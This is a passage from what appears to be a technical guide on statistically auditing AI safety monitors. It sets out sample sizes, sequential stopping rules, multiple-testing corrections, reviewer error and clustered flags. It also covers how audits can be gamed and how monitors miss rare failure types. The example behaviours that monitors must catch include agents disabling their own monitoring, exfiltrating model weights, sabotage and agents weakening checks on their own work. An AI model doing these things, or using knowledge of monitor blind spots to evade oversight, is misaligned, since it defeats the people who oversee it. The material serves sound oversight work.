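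For overall precision, the auditor can avoid the difficulty by sampling each flag type in proportion to its size. The 112-flag plan then remains valid, because differences between types can only reduce the chance that a monitor at the threshold has 15 or fewer errors in the sample.

### A separate claim for each flag type

A pooled audit can pass a monitor that is useless for one kind of behaviour. Suppose 100 of the month's 2,000 flags are for an agent trying to disable its own monitoring, and all 100 are wrong. If 1,800 of the other 1,900 are correct, overall precision is still 90%. A random sample of 112 flags contains about six of the failing type on average, and the monitor passes the audit 91% of the time.

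Overall recall can hide the same kind of failure. If all 200 missed cases were attempts to copy the model's weights out of the company, and the monitor caught no others, its recall for that behaviour would be zero. Its overall recall would still be 90%, and it would pass the pooled audit as often as before.

Strata can differ greatly in practice. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, tested software that decides whether two supplier records belong to companies with the same owner. The best method found 100.0% of the true links between companies with identical names, 49.9% of those whose names shared a distinctive word, and 4.2% of those whose names shared none. Weighted by the number of links in each group, overall recall is about 67%, which is more than 15 points from the recall in any of the three groups.

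Gray and colleagues checked ten paragraphs for each of the 14 topics their model identifies. Overall precision was 78%, but it ranged from 30% for financing conditions to 100% for wages and three other topics. The overall figure counts every topic equally, so it isn't the precision for the whole collection, where some topics are much more common than others. Ten paragraphs are too few to approve a topic at the 80% threshold, because even ten correct out of ten gives an exact lower bound of 74%. They are enough to reject financing conditions, since three correct out of ten gives an upper bound of 61%.

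Suppose the gate requires more than 80% precision for each of ten flag types, and each type has 200 flags a month and a true precision of 90%. Applying the 112-flag plan to every type takes 1,120 flags. Each type passes 91% of the time, so if the results are independent, all ten pass only 38% of the time. For a 90% chance that all ten pass, each type needs a pass rate of about 99%, which takes about 195 flags per type, or about 1,950 of the month's 2,000 flags.

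For a claim about this month's flags alone, the finite-population correction reduces 195 flags to about 100 per type, or 1,000 in total.

Making a separate recall claim for each flag type requires a far larger sample. Reviewers can use a single sample of unflagged transcripts for all ten types, noting the type of each missed case. But if each type has 180 correct flags and 20 missed cases, the limit is 45 missed cases per type instead of 450 overall. The required sample rises from 43,100 to about 431,000, or about 300,000 after the finite-population correction. Even then, each type has only a 90% chance of passing. Most developers could not review that many transcripts, so they should make separate recall claims for a few severe types and pool the others, or test the rare types with planted cases.

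The auditor has to define the flag types before seeing any results. Otherwise the developer could merge a failing type with a larger, better one so that the combination passes.

When a type has few flags, reading them all is often simplest. For a type with 30 flags in the month, a plan that allows no wrong flags needs a sample of only 11, but a type with three wrong flags out of 30 would pass only 24% of the time. For that type to pass at least nine times in ten, the auditor has to check 25 of the 30 and allow three wrong flags. Reading the other five removes the sampling error.

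Even checking all 30 flags may not support a claim about future flags. If 27 are correct, the exact lower bound is about 76%. The developer would need about four months of flags to reach the 112 in the standard plan, and the monitor and the agents would have to stay the same throughout.

### When multiple tests need a correction

How a gate combines the results of several tests determines whether each test needs a stricter standard.

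If the gate opens only when every flag type passes, each test can use the full 5% significance level, as the precision and recall audits can. A monitor with one type below the threshold passes the gate only if that type passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The results for the other nine types cannot raise the monitor's chance of passing above 5%, whether or not they are independent.

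Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle. In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger applied it to products that must meet several standards. Berger showed that testing each standard separately, and accepting the product only if it passes every test, can meet the chosen consumer's risk exactly while keeping the producer's risk as low as possible. Likewise, guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, requires no statistical adjustment for clinical trials in which a drug must show a benefit on every primary measure.

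The chance of a false pass is often much lower than 5%. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives an example in which two failing components, tested independently at level α, both pass with probability α², or one time in 400 when α is 5%. Some statisticians therefore propose looser individual tests, which *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions as a way to reduce false fails.

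Loosening the test for each flag type because every type must pass would be a mistake for a safety gate. If two types were both exactly at the threshold, the auditor could test each at a 22% significance level and still have only a 5% chance that both passed. But if one type were at the threshold and the other were excellent, the gate would wrongly open about 22% of the time. Separate audits are meant to catch a monitor that works well for most behaviours but fails for one.

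Requiring every flag type to pass causes more false fails, so the developer has to correct for those rather than for false passes. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) proves the corresponding result for companies that compare two versions of a product on several measures. When every test must pass, the significance level can stay the same, but each test needs a lower chance of a false fail. Dividing the 10% allowance among ten types gives 1% each. This limits the overall chance of a false fail to 10% even if the results are related, and it requires almost the same sample size as the calculation for independent types.

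The correction for false passes is necessary when any one pass is enough, including when a developer repeats a failed audit. For example, a developer might try ten versions of a monitor, each with a precision of exactly 80%, and deploy the agent if any version passes. With independent samples and the 112-flag plan, at least one version would pass 38% of the time. Dividing the 5% limit on false passes equally among the versions gives 0.5% each. An audit then needs about 200 flags to have a 90% chance of passing a version with 90% precision.

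Separate permissions for each type can also require this correction. A developer might let agents work on any task whose flag type has passed its audit. If a type is below the threshold, its permission has at most a 5% chance of being granted wrongly. But if all ten types are at the threshold and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false permission is about 40%. To promise 95% confidence in the whole list of permissions, the developer has to test each type at 0.5%. If it promises 95% confidence only in each individual permission, it can test each type at 5%, but it should publish all ten results, including the failures.

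## Stopping an audit early without invalidating it

Reviewers deliver verdicts one at a time, and a monitor may look clearly good long before flag 112, so stopping early would save work. But an auditor who keeps recalculating an ordinary confidence bound and stops at the first favourable result will pass too many bad monitors.

### The effect of repeated checks

Take a monitor with exactly 80% precision and an auditor who recalculates the exact 95% lower bound after every flag. The monitor can pass at flag 14 with no errors, at flag 22 with one, at flag 30 with two, and so on up to flag 112 with 15. Each of these would be a valid plan if the auditor used it alone. Adding up the chances that the monitor first passes at each point gives the overall chance of a false pass:

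| Flags checked | One check at the end | A check after every flag |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 22 | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 11.8% |
| 82 | 4.6% | 14.9% |
| 112 | 4.7% | 16.9% |

Checking less often reduces the chance of wrongly passing the monitor, but not enough. If the auditor calculates the bound after every 20 flags and gives up at 100, that chance is 8.3%. With no limit on the number of flags, the monitor will eventually pass. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that continuously checking an ordinary test is certain to produce a false positive.

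Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated exactly how much repeated testing raises the false-positive rate for yes-or-no outcomes. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a scenario in which ten tests of accumulating data raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Each test would have to use a significance level of 1.07% to bring the overall rate back to 5%. The rate rises somewhat less for yes-or-no data, because early samples are often too small to give a significant result. A table in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* puts the false-positive rate after 100 tests at 22.7% for binomial data and 37.4% for normally distributed measurements.

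The same problem arises when an AI system generates answers, checks them and decides when to release one. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) compares stopping rules for such systems. One informal rule released an answer on 77% of the tasks the system could not solve, and another did so on 23%. A rule that accounted for the repeated checks, set to a 10% error level, released no answers on those tasks and still released answers on 77% of the solvable ones.

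### Wald's test of 80% against 90%

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, described in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), allows a decision after every observation. It compares how well two possible values explain the data. In the example, these are precisions of 80%, which should rarely pass, and 90%, which should usually pass.

A correct flag is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely at 90% precision as at 80%, and a wrong flag is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 times as likely. The auditor multiplies these ratios or, more conveniently, adds their logarithms to a score that starts at zero. Each correct flag adds ln(1.125) = 0.118 and each wrong one subtracts 0.693, so one wrong flag cancels about six correct ones.

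The error rates set the two stopping limits. A passing result should be 18 times as likely for the good monitor as for the bad one, because the good one should pass 90% of the time and the bad one 5%. A failing result should occur 10% of the time for the good monitor and 95% for the bad one. The limits are therefore

pass at ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, fail at ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

The auditor continues while the score is between the pass and fail thresholds. The audit can pass after as few as 25 flags if all are correct, or fail after as few as four if all are wrong.

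The average length of the audit is the average final score divided by the average change per flag. With 90% precision, the score ends near 2.89 nine times in ten and near −2.25 otherwise, so the average final score is 2.38. Each flag adds 0.9 × 0.118 − 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.0367 on average, so the audit averages about 65 flags. With 80% precision, the final score averages −1.99 and each flag subtracts an average of 0.0444, so the audit averages about 45 flags. The fixed plan needs 112 flags in both cases.

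These figures assume that the score stops exactly at a limit, but a wrong flag can carry it well past −2.25, so real audits run several flags longer. The error rates are approximate for the same reason. The limits guarantee only that false passes stay below 1 in 18 (5.6%) and false fails below 10.5%. A developer who needs to keep false passes strictly below 5% can raise the passing score to ln(20) = 3.00, which makes the shortest pass 26 flags. The calculation also assumes the flags are independent draws from a large population with constant precision.

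Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one at either of the two chosen values. Their proof does not cover values in between, where the test is slowest. At a precision of 85.5%, the score tends neither to rise nor to fall, so the average audit takes about 80 flags, and roughly a quarter of audits need more than 112.

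*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that clinical researchers rarely adopted Wald's test because it might never end when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. The test does eventually end, but nobody can say in advance when. The auditor can set a cap of, say, 200 flags and fail any monitor for which the test has not reached a decision by then. This cannot increase false passes, although it fails a few more good monitors.

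A cap also limits the work spent on a monitor that isn't going to pass. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a system that repairs a safety classifier after its traffic changes and requires each repair to pass an audit of 300 labels. Of 100 simulated episodes, 87 ended in a successful repair, but seven of those needed audits of 1,500 to 3,600 labels. The other 13 did not pass at any audit size. In one episode, 13 audits used up all 3,720 available labels, and the classifier's recall ended where it had started.

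Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, show how much the savings depend on the distance from the threshold. They adapted Wald's limits to test whether a classifier treated men and women differently by more than 5 percentage points, with at most 4,000 queries and 20 runs per classifier. When the gap in positive decisions was 17 points, the audit reached the right answer every time, after about 200 queries on average. On the same dataset, the gaps in true positive rate (recall) were about 8 points, and 70% to 80% of those audits ended without a conclusion. A fixed audit was always right in these cases, but it used all 3,362 cases that defined the right answer. They use the limits as working thresholds and do not claim exact error rates.

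### A few planned looks

Reviewers may find it easier to work in batches than to update a score after every flag. A group-sequential design allows a few looks at the data, usually two to five, and sets a stricter standard at each so the total error stays at 5%. Double sampling is a simple example with two looks.

The designs differ in how they divide the permitted error among the looks. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the two best-known rules. Pocock's rule uses the same critical value at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts with a very strict one and relaxes it as data accumulate. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* reports a trial of dialysis timing in intensive care that used O'Brien and Fleming's rule with three looks, at significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. The two extra looks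 raised the planned number of patients from 546 to 560.

*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* finds a similar increase in maximum sample size in simulations. Without adjustment, the false-positive rate rose above 8% with two looks at the data and above 11% with four. O'Brien-Fleming limits kept it near 5% and, with one interim look, increased the maximum sample by 0.4% to 3.8%.

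*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that a trial can change the number and timing of its looks if it has specified a spending function in advance. This function states how much of the 5% may have been used after any given share of the sample. An audit can do the same, which suits a review team that can't predict how many flags it will finish each week. The team still needs a planned maximum sample size.

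### Betting against the threshold

Describing Wald's test as a series of bets leads to methods that need no maximum sample size or schedule of checks. Suppose the auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and, before opening each flag, bets half of the current money that the flag is correct, at odds that would be fair if precision were 80%. A winning bet earns a quarter of the stake, so a correct flag multiplies the money by 1.125 and a wrong one halves it. These are the two ratios in Wald's test, so the test's score is the logarithm of the auditor's money.

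If precision is exactly 80%, each bet leaves the average amount unchanged, because 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. If precision is lower, the average shrinks. Ville's inequality then limits how often luck can make the auditor rich:

P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

For α = 5%, the target is $20. Suppose the auditor stops betting once they have $20. The average outcome cannot exceed the original $1, but it would if more than one audit in twenty ended with $20. This one-in-twenty limit holds however long the audit lasts and whenever the auditor checks the results. Statisticians call the auditor's running total an e-process and the guarantee anytime-valid.

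The auditor may change the stake after every flag, as long as the choice depends only on earlier results. This matters because staking half is too aggressive if precision is really 85%. The money then tends to shrink, although the monitor is above the threshold. Wald's test passes such a monitor only about 38% of the time, much like the fixed plan. The auditor can avoid guessing by spreading the first dollar evenly over all the stakes that suit precisions between 80% and 100%. After *x* correct and *e* wrong flags, the total is

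W = 5 ∫ *q*^*x* (1 − *q*)^*e* d*q* / (0.8^*x* 0.2^*e*), integrating over *q* from 0.8 to 1.

The monitor passes when W reaches 20. The price of this freedom is a larger sample than a single planned check would need:

| Wrong flags so far | Flags needed with one planned check | Wald's test | Spread bets |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 14 | 25 | 20 |
| 1 | 22 | 32 | 31 |
| 5 | 50 | 59 | 66 |
| 10 | 82 | 94 | 103 |
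| 15 | 112 | 128 | 138 |

If wrong flags arrive at the average rate, a monitor with 95% precision passes after about 40 flags, the example monitor after about 110, and one with 85% precision after about 550. For the example monitor, spread bets save almost nothing compared with the fixed plan. They are useful when the developer has little idea how good the monitor is or can't be sure the auditor will keep to a schedule.

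The same bets produce a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with 95% probability. The auditor repeats the betting calculation for every candidate precision and discards any candidate for which the money has reached $20. The lowest remaining candidate is the lower bound. With 100 correct flags out of 110, this bound is 81.2%, whereas the exact bound for a fixed sample is 85.1%.

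*On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) traces the idea to Hoeffding, Darling and Robbins, and Lai. It also shows that for yes-or-no data, the auditor can update the bets with constant computation per observation. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) extended the betting approach to any quantity with known upper and lower limits, so the auditor can weight some transcripts more than others.

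After deployment, the auditor can reverse the bets to detect a decline. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a statistics library, describes an alarm that sounds when an anytime-valid bound shows that the average error rate since monitoring began is too high. This average responds slowly. If precision were 90% for a year and then fell to 70%, its average would take another year to fall to 80%. GLIDE therefore suggests averaging only recent batches to detect recent changes.

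### Extending the bets to recall

Recall is harder to bet on because its denominator, the number of real cases, is unknown. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* by turning each candidate ratio into a sum. To test a recall of 80%, the auditor scores each caught case +0.2, each missed case −0.8, and each harmless transcript zero. The total is positive only if recall is above 80%. In the invented month, with 1,800 cases caught and 200 missed, the total is 1,800 × 0.2 − 200 × 0.8 = 200. With 450 missed, recall would be exactly 80% and the total would be zero.

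The auditor can then sample flagged and unflagged transcripts at different rates, weight each value to correct for this, and bet that the total is positive. Repeating the test for other candidate values of recall gives a confidence sequence for it. The same method works for the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The bets have to be small, because a single missed case from traffic sampled at a low rate has a large weight and could otherwise make the auditor's betting balance negative.

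Lin and colleagues developed the method for wildlife records that determine payments to landowners in Kenya, where experts can check only a fraction of the species labels. They also use predictions of the likely corrections to decide which records to check. Bad predictions make the interval wider but do not invalidate it. Their main comparison counts the checks needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, with 95.5% confidence. The anytime-valid figures are medians over 100 runs:

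| Dataset | Fixed-size Wald interval | Anytime-valid, random sampling | Anytime-valid, targeted sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kenyan wildlife | 1,481 | 814 | 603 |
| CIFAR-10N (images) | 1,434 | 980 | 790 |
| ReImageNet (images) | 748 | 1,539 | 1,394 |
| CleanCoNLL (text) | 119 | 293 | 281 |

The anytime-valid methods needed about twice as many checks as the Wald interval on the last two datasets, but fewer on the first two, where good predictions more than offset the extra checks that early stopping requires. The comparison favours the Wald interval in one respect, because its sample sizes use the true variance, which an auditor wouldn't know. For F1 and other nonlinear scores, targeted sampling needed 36% to 71% fewer checks than random sampling.

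Early stopping reduces the number of reviews, but an audit still needs many because missed cases are rare. Suppose reviewers have read all 2,000 flags and the auditor applies Wald's test to the unflagged traffic, comparing 450 missed cases with 200. Each harmless transcript adds only 0.00025 to the score, while a missed case subtracts 0.81. The monitor therefore can't pass until the auditor has reviewed about 11,500 transcripts, even if none is a missed case. On average, the test takes about 27,000 transcripts for the example monitor and about 17,300 for a monitor at the threshold, compared with 43,100 under the fixed plan. The reduction is worthwhile, but most developers would still find 27,000 reviews impractical.

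For some claims, the option to stop early saves almost no work. Lin and colleagues prove that a procedure must check at least 95% of the records on average if it may wrongly declare a species absent at most 5% of the time, even when only one record contains it. With the same 5% limit, an auditor would have to read about 948,000 of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts on average to show that they contain no missed cases.

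### Risk-limiting election audits

Election officials in the United States already use stopping rules like this. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw paper ballots at random until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and count every ballot by hand if it never is. If the reported winner really lost, the chance that the audit stops without correcting the result is at most a chosen risk limit, such as 5%. Colorado ran the first regular statewide audits of this type in 2017.

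BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012, is a version of Wald's test. Suppose one of two candidates reportedly won 60% of the vote. Each sampled ballot for that candidate multiplies the evidence by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each ballot for the opponent multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. With a 5% risk limit, officials stop when the evidence reaches 20. If the reported share is right, this takes about 150 ballots on average, even in a very large election. With a reported share of 51%, it takes about 15,000 ballots. When the margin in Georgia's 2020 presidential contest was a fraction of a percentage point, officials counted all the roughly five million ballots by hand.

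Election officials also combine evidence from different strata. In some counties, their machines let them compare each paper ballot with the machine's record of it, and in others they don't. SUITE, a method that Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues published in 2018, audits each group of counties in the way its machines allow. The audit can stop only when the combined evidence rules out every division of counting errors between the groups that would have changed the winner. The stratified recall plan already guards against every division of missed cases in this way, and a sequential version could also stop early.

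An inconclusive election audit leads to a full count, which settles the question. Reviewers can likewise settle a precision audit by reading all 2,000 flags. But no developer could read a million transcripts to settle a recall audit, so the gate has to stay closed if that audit is inconclusive.

### Searching for failures

All these methods need random samples, at least within each stratum. Many auditors of AI systems instead try a few cases, follow up whatever looks suspicious, and stop when they have seen enough. Zhou and colleagues ask what such a search can prove, and test two hypotheses side by side.

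The "model's null" is that the system meets the performance threshold in every group of cases that makes up at least a chosen share of the traffic. The auditor bets against whichever group looks weakest. If the money reaches $20, the auditor has shown with 95% confidence that at least one group falls below the threshold. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search strategy will settle on a failing group within a set budget. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular search. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully reject the auditor's null before the budget runs out, because the search might still find a failing group.

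A pass rules out a failing group only if the search strategy would eventually find one that exists. In simulations on 448 science questions, with weaknesses planted in chemistry, less capable search strategies often passed flawed systems. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it after 15 to 25 questions. That few is plausible for severe failures. If one flag type has only 50% precision, an auditor who bets on that figure against the 80% threshold will reach $20 after about 15 flags on average.

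The second experiment used an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The search learned to concentrate on the weak categories and could correctly show that the system was not reliable in every category.

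The cases from such a search cannot be used to estimate average performance. An auditor who looks for bad flags may find that 20 of the 50 they review are wrong, even if 90% of all flags that month are correct. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for AI-scored customer service transcripts. If people review only the transcripts with uncertain or striking scores, the average of their verdicts can stay wrong even after infinitely many reviews. Auditors can fix this by giving every transcript a known chance of review and correcting for the unequal chances, as Pinterest does. Ao and colleagues build anytime-valid intervals from the corrected results, so the auditor can choose what to review next and when to stop. This correction does not work if some transcripts have no chance of review.

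### Deciding which outputs people review

A sequential rule can also control the review process. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) study a stream of AI decisions, each with a confidence score. People review every decision whose score is below a moving threshold and spot-check a small random share of the rest. Whenever a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises, so people review more. The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape review below a target α. If each error is a dangerous transcript that the AI judged harmless, a 20% target corresponds to 80% recall for the whole pipeline.

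In a test on 7,040 responses to harmful requests, GPT-5.4 judged whether each response complied, and human labels were treated as correct. The share of errors that went undetected was close to the target. On a second set of 1,361 responses, which included attacks designed to fool automated judges, that share was slightly above the target for two of the three methods.

Errors were common in these tests, at 30% and 21% of responses. For the simplest method, the gap between the expected share of escaped errors and the target is at most

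(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / (number of errors),

where *η* controls how fast the threshold moves and *γ* is the spot-check rate. Suppose a developer used this method on the invented month, with its 2,000 real cases, and spot-checked 1% of transcripts. That would mean up to 10,000 spot checks, and the 1/*γ* term alone would allow a gap of 5 percentage points. At a spot-check rate of 0.1%, it would allow 50 points.

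Gibbs and colleagues offer a version for rare errors that instead limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions. Like an elusion rate, this share can be very small even when most real cases escape. Both versions control an expected error rate and assume that reviewers are always right. They can help a developer decide where to send reviewers, but they do not give the 95% confidence about recall that the gate requires.

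## Wrong labels, related flags and AI reviewers

Every sample size so far is based on the assumptions that reviewers are always right and that sampled transcripts are independent of each other. Neither is quite true in practice. A precision audit can tolerate small departures from these assumptions, but even a tiny rate of reviewer error can reverse the result of a recall audit.

### Phantom misses

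Suppose reviewers recognise every real case but wrongly label 0.1% of harmless unflagged transcripts as real. If they read all of the invented month's unflagged traffic, they would find the 200 real cases the monitor missed and wrongly add about 1,000 harmless transcripts. Recall would then appear to be 1,800 out of 3,000, or 60%, when it is actually 90%.

The audit of 43,100 unflagged transcripts allows 12 misses, but these reviewers would report about 52, of which only 9 would be real. An average of one false call per audit would cut the example monitor's chance of passing from 90% to 82%.

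The opposite error is more dangerous because it makes a monitor more likely to pass the gate. If reviewers overlook one in five of the missed cases they read, a monitor with exactly 80% recall passes 22% of the time instead of 5%.

Precision audits are less sensitive to wrong labels because real and false flags are both fairly common. Still, if reviewers mislabel 5% of real flags and 5% of false ones, the example monitor's apparent precision is 86%, and it passes the 112-flag plan only about half the time. Reviewers who see the monitor's explanation beside each flag may also tend to accept it. If they mark one in five false flags as real, a monitor with precision right at the 80% threshold passes about 27% of the time.

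### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for such errors in 1978. It uses the reviewers' sensitivity (Se), the share of real cases they call real, and their specificity (Sp), the share of harmless transcripts they call harmless. If θ is the true share of real cases, the share that reviewers call real is

*a* = θ Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

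θ̂ = (*a* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, *a* is 0.12%, specificity is 99.9% and sensitivity is 100%. The formula gives 0.02%, or 200 misses, which is correct.

The auditor, however, has to estimate all three inputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance when *n* transcripts go into the audit and the error rates come from *m*₀ transcripts known to be harmless and *m*₁ known to be real:

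V = [*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

With 43,100 transcripts in the audit, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of about 166 misses. Measuring specificity on 1,000 harmless transcripts adds a standard deviation of about 1,000 misses, five times the number the auditor wants to estimate. The result would be negative if the reviewers reported 40 misses in the sample instead of 52.

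The auditor would need roughly 320,000 audited transcripts, and another 320,000 known to be harmless, to distinguish 200 misses from 450 with the gate's error rates. A developer who could label that many transcripts with certainty would not need the correction.

Weak reviewers also make the denominator small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, and dividing by its square multiplies the variance by 25.

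### Second reviews

Removing the phantom misses takes much less work than correcting for them. The first reviewers report only about 52 misses, so a more careful reviewer, or adjudicator, can examine every one. The example monitor passes 87% of the time if the adjudicator wrongly confirms 1% of the phantoms, but only 47% of the time if the adjudicator confirms 10%. A 10% rate is a real possibility, since a harmless transcript that looked like sabotage to one person may well look like sabotage to another.

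Re-examining only the apparent misses can lower their number but not raise it, so this procedure favours the developer. It also doesn't find the real cases that the first reviewers overlooked. Mixing in transcripts that the first reviewers cleared would disguise the purpose of the second review, but a random sample of them will contain almost no real cases, so it can't be used to measure how many the reviewers overlook. That can be measured by planting known cases among the transcripts they review.

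Several reviewers could instead read each transcript. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators independently labelled each of 2,264 actions by AI agents that operate computers, and a majority vote settled disagreements. If three reviewers each independently made false calls on 0.1% of harmless transcripts, the majority would misjudge only 3 of the 997,800 in the invented month. However, real reviewers share some mistakes, and reading 43,100 transcripts three times takes 129,300 reviews. A precision audit of 112 flags is small enough for routine double review, with a third person settling disagreements.

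### How far reviewers agree

Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Here *P*ₒ is the share of items on which two reviewers agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their overall rate of "yes" answers but gave them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

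How often reviewers of agent transcripts agree varies widely with the question. In *Hippo* (2026), two annotators agreed on 195 of 200 records of agents using websites, a kappa of 0.95. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), crowd workers answered yes-or-no questions about whether one AI agent had used tactics such as manipulation on another. On the 53 transcripts that two people rated, they agreed 68% of the time, a kappa of 0.27. Many monitor flags allege deception or sabotage, which take the same kind of interpretation as manipulation, so a developer shouldn't assume that its reviewers will agree as often as Hippo's annotators did.

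High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 agent runs that a benchmark's human annotators had marked as successful, and rejected 8 of them. In one of the 8, the agent was supposed to find a product pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. Agreement can also be higher because annotators start from the same material. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two annotators each checked complete agent records against a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. Their kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, but both could have accepted the same mistake in the draft.

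When real cases are rare, raw agreement between reviewers is almost uninformative. Suppose two reviewers read the same 43,100 unflagged transcripts, and each recognises every real case but independently mislabels 0.1% of the rest as real. They agree on 99.8% of transcripts, yet kappa is only 0.17. About 95 transcripts are called real by at least one reviewer, but only about 9 by both.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared AI judges with human annotators. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one common type of violation and slightly below zero on two rare ones. The paper attributes the low scores to a known weakness of kappa, which a few disagreements can lower sharply when nearly all answers are "no". That explanation is reasonable when a judge's overall accuracy is what matters. In a recall audit, however, those few disagreements determine whether the monitor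 passes, so the auditor should report how many apparent misses a second reviewer confirmed.

### Flags that are right or wrong together

One agent run may hand subtasks to several agents, each with its own transcript, and one user may start hundreds of runs with the same instructions. If something harmless in that user's setup triggers the monitor, all the resulting flags are false positives.

This doesn't matter if a computer picks individual flags at random and the claim concerns only that month. The random draw makes the calculation valid however closely the flags are related. It does matter if the auditor samples whole runs or users, or makes a claim about future traffic. The variance then grows by a factor called the design effect:

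1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of sampled flags per group. The intraclass correlation ρ is 0 if flags from the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong.

Suppose the auditor picks 28 agent runs at random and checks all four flags from each, 112 in total, because reviewers have to read the whole run anyway. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, and the sample is equivalent to about 45 independent flags. If ρ is 1, it is equivalent to 28. With ρ at 1, a monitor with 80% precision passes the 112-flag plan 16% of the time instead of 4.7%, and the example monitor passes 69% of the time instead of 91%.

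Even reading every flag may provide little evidence about future traffic. If the month's 2,000 flags came from 50 users with 40 flags each, and ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 12.7. The 2,000 flags would then provide only as much evidence as about 157 independent ones, and the lower bound on future precision would fall from 88.8% to about 85%.

Real groups are much less even than this. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI research organisation Transluce, used AI judges to search coding sessions for agents that weakened checks on their own work, and found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions. One user accounted for 41 of the cases, and no other user had more than six. That user may have had so many because their instructions set explicit review rules that agents could break. Without those 41 cases, the rate would be about 1.1%.

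When users have unequal numbers of cases, an effective number of independent cases is (Σ*m*ᵢ)²/Σ*m*ᵢ², where *m*ᵢ is the number of cases from user *i*. This is Kish's formula, which Dobi and colleagues use to show how much unequal weights reduce the effective size of their samples. Transluce's breakdown by user lists 76 severe cases. If cases from the same user always had the same outcome, those 76 would carry about as much information as three independent cases.

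For a claim about future traffic, the sampling unit should therefore be the largest group whose flags are likely to share a cause, often the user or project. The auditor can draw units at random and check one random flag from each. This counts every unit equally, however many flags it has, so to estimate precision per flag the auditor has to weight each result by the number of flags in its unit.

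Another option is to check several flags per unit and calculate the uncertainty with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole units. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this with the Rogan-Gladen correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and its sensitivity and specificity on 164 labelled pairs were 87.1% and 96.8%. Each of 10,000 rounds resampled 82 papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, and corrected the result. This method accounts for both related flags and wrong labels, but like any bootstrap it is unreliable with only a few units or no observed errors.

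Labels from the same reviewer also form a group. If ten people split 43,100 transcripts evenly, each labels 4,310. A correlation of only 0.001 between labels from the same reviewer, perhaps because one reviewer misunderstood a rule, gives a design effect of 5.3. The auditor should assign transcripts to reviewers at random and compare the reviewers' rates of "yes" answers before combining their labels.

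### AI auditors on METR's transcripts

An AI reviewer can read every transcript. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) lists a model that costs about 4 cents per transcript, or roughly $40,000 for the invented month. The usefulness of the labels depends on the model's error rates, and measuring those requires transcripts that people have already labelled.

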